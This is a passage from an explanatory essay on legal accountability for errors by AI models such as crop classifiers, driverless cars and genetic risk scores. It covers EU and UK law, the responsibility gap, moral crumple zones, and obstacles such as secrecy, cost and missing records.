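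The EU AI Act provides a right that is broader in one respect. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a model's role in a decision based on its output and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final decision. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

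The right has no practical effect yet because it covers only systems that count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants, and the rules that define "high-risk" do not yet apply. The Commission acknowledged this consequence of its proposed delay in a presentation that the Council circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, made the delay law, so the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

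Even then, the farmer may have no right under Article 86. Annex III includes decisions about "essential public assistance benefits", which the EU AI Act's *Recital 58* describes as health care, social security, certain social services, and social and housing assistance, but not farm payments. An office could also argue that its satellite check is a narrow procedural task, which the Act exempts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that checks a job applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. This argument looks weak, because a crop label is a model's estimate rather than a recorded fact like a register entry.

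A farmer who is refused a payment could therefore be covered by neither law, because an official signed the refusal and farm payments are not a listed benefit. The farmer would then have to rely on the ordinary duty of public authorities to give reasons, which predates both laws and applies however the office made its decision.

### What a court can presume

Someone injured by a driverless car has to prove that the car was defective without being able to examine its software. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless.

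The claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

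The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. It can presume in the same way that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite. The pedestrian therefore doesn't have to explain the network, and the company that built it bears the risk that it can't be explained.

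The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Rules from 1985 still govern claims about earlier products.

The United Kingdom assigns responsibility for driverless cars more directly. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's crash comparisons. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can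 then claim against the manufacturer. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme in operation in the second half of 2027.

| Rule | What it provides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the ruling in C-203/22 | An explanation of solely automated decisions | Applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
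| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, logs and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A company answerable for how the car drives | Passed in May 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| US rule on laboratory-developed tests | Federal review of genetic and other tests | Struck down in March 2025 |

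### Models that the rules miss

In the United States, a laboratory that designs and runs its own genetic test can usually sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the FDA does review some tests sold directly to consumers. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate laboratories' own tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Laboratories still need federal certification under a law called CLIA. Inspectors check whether a laboratory measures DNA accurately, but not whether the result predicts disease, so a laboratory could read every variant correctly and still sell a score that overstates everyone's risk by a factor of two.

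Weather and farm models mostly fall outside the European rules as well. Forecasting the weather or a harvest is not a listed high-risk use. Under the amended Act, a model can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of a regulated product, but only if it protects health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft places farm yield forecasting outside this definition. A weather model that controls the gates of a drinking-water reservoir might count as high-risk under a separate entry for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes that entry.

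The Product Liability Directive offers little help with these models either. It does not compensate for purely financial losses or for damage to property used only for work, so a farmer who loses a crop after a bad forecast cannot claim. It does cover damage to a family's home, such as from a flood, but it does not treat information as a product, which would probably exclude a published forecast. The farmer and the family would both have to rely on a contract or prove under national law that the forecaster or reservoir operator was negligent. Proving a failure to take reasonable care is difficult when even a good forecast is often wrong.

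Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to driverless cars, because EU vehicle-safety law covers them. Lawmakers are to add corresponding requirements to the vehicle rules instead.

### When nobody could have predicted the error

The law can make someone pay for an error without settling who is to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and can control it. A programmer who writes every rule meets this condition. If a machine learns its own rules and keeps changing them in use, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict or control a particular action, so blaming them would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some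 of the harm they do.

Critics reply that makers and users are responsible for choosing to rely on a machine that they know will make errors, even if they cannot predict which ones. In the unlit crossing example, the target for taxis allowed one missed pedestrian in 10 million encounters. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that met this target would still miss someone about every four and a half years. The company cannot know who that will be, but it accepted the risk by starting the service, much as a drug company accepts that a few patients will have a severe reaction.

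The reply covers many cases that look like gaps. An analyst who uses the wheat model in barley country without visiting any barley fields is responsible for the wrong labels, because a routine check would have revealed the problem. The reply works less well when a company has tested carefully, published an honest error rate and operated within it. It is fair to make the company pay for the injury, but much less clear that anyone did anything wrong. Matthias's gap therefore seems real for blame but not for compensation. It is also smaller for current taxis and crop models than for the machines he had in mind, because the models now in use generally change only when their developers release a new version.

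Blame for an opaque model's errors may be misplaced. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

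The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her one task, so the blame was partly deserved. But Uber had designed the one-second pause in braking and had assigned her hours of monotonous monitoring, which people are known to do badly.

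The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could easily end up in the same position, and so could a doctor. The National Academies note that practitioners commonly take advice from medical-imaging models but remain responsible for the patient's safety. A doctor who cannot tell why a model missed a tumour has that responsibility with very little control.

Human review can also be too quick to be meaningful. In another invented example, an official who has to review 300 flagged fields in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. The European Commission accounts for this problem in its recruitment guidance, which classes applicant-ranking software as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because in practice the ranking strongly influences whom they choose. The UK's immunity for the person in the driving seat addresses Elish's concern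 more directly.

### Secrecy, cost and missing records

Nobody may be accountable for a model's errors, even if experts could easily explain the model. For example, a patient cannot find out which variants raised a polygenic score if the company keeps the weights secret. The ruling in C-203/22 gives Europeans a way to have a court examine such a secret when the score leads to an automated decision, but not when a doctor uses the score as one fact among several.

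Going to court takes time and money. The credit case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Vienna court decided to refer the case in February 2022. The ruling came three years later, and the case then returned to Vienna.

Examining a model can cost more than a person with a small claim could win. Suppose the office has refused each of the 98 honest farmers €600, and an expert charges €2,000 to examine the model. No single farmer has a financial reason to hire the expert, although together they have lost €58,800. If they shared one report, each would pay about €20. A farmers' union or an ombudsman could arrange this, but only if it learns that the refusals have a common cause.

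Farmers must send photos marked with their location when the satellite result is uncertain, but ARC2020's *The CAP Seen from Space* describes how this can be too hard for those with a poor internet connection, an old phone or little experience with such tools. Millet News' *Farmers in İskeçe warn of subsidy losses over satellite "monitoring" system* (2026) reports that farmers in north-eastern Greece asked for a longer deadline to correct flagged parcels and warned that hundreds of them could lose subsidies. By contrast, the European Commission's *Satellite tech and smart data take root* (2025) credits the monitoring with the correction of more than 3 million hectares in 2024, and says that farmers can now avoid penalties by changing their applications almost until the payment date. Whether farmers see the system as help or as an accusation may depend largely on how easily they can reply.

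Missing records are the hardest obstacle to overcome later. A counterfactual explanation requires the version of the model that made the decision and the data it used at the time. If the office retrains its model every spring and overwrites the old one, nobody can reconstruct last year's refusal, however simple the model was. The disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive does not fully solve this problem for injured people, because it covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, which excludes logs the company never kept. Without those logs, the claimant would need one of the other presumptions.

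Such records need too little storage to justify not keeping them. Four hundred numbers for each of Ireland's 1.3 million parcels, at four bytes per number, take about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The office would also need to keep each version of the model, the label and its confidence, and a note of what the official did with them.

How long records need to be kept depends on how late an error can be discovered. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, companies and users will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be enough for a farmer who appeals within weeks. But the woman who learned that she was in the top 5 percent for heart disease might not question the result for thirty years. To check it then, the laboratory would need to have kept her DNA data, the weights used to calculate her score, and the scores of the people it compared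 her with.
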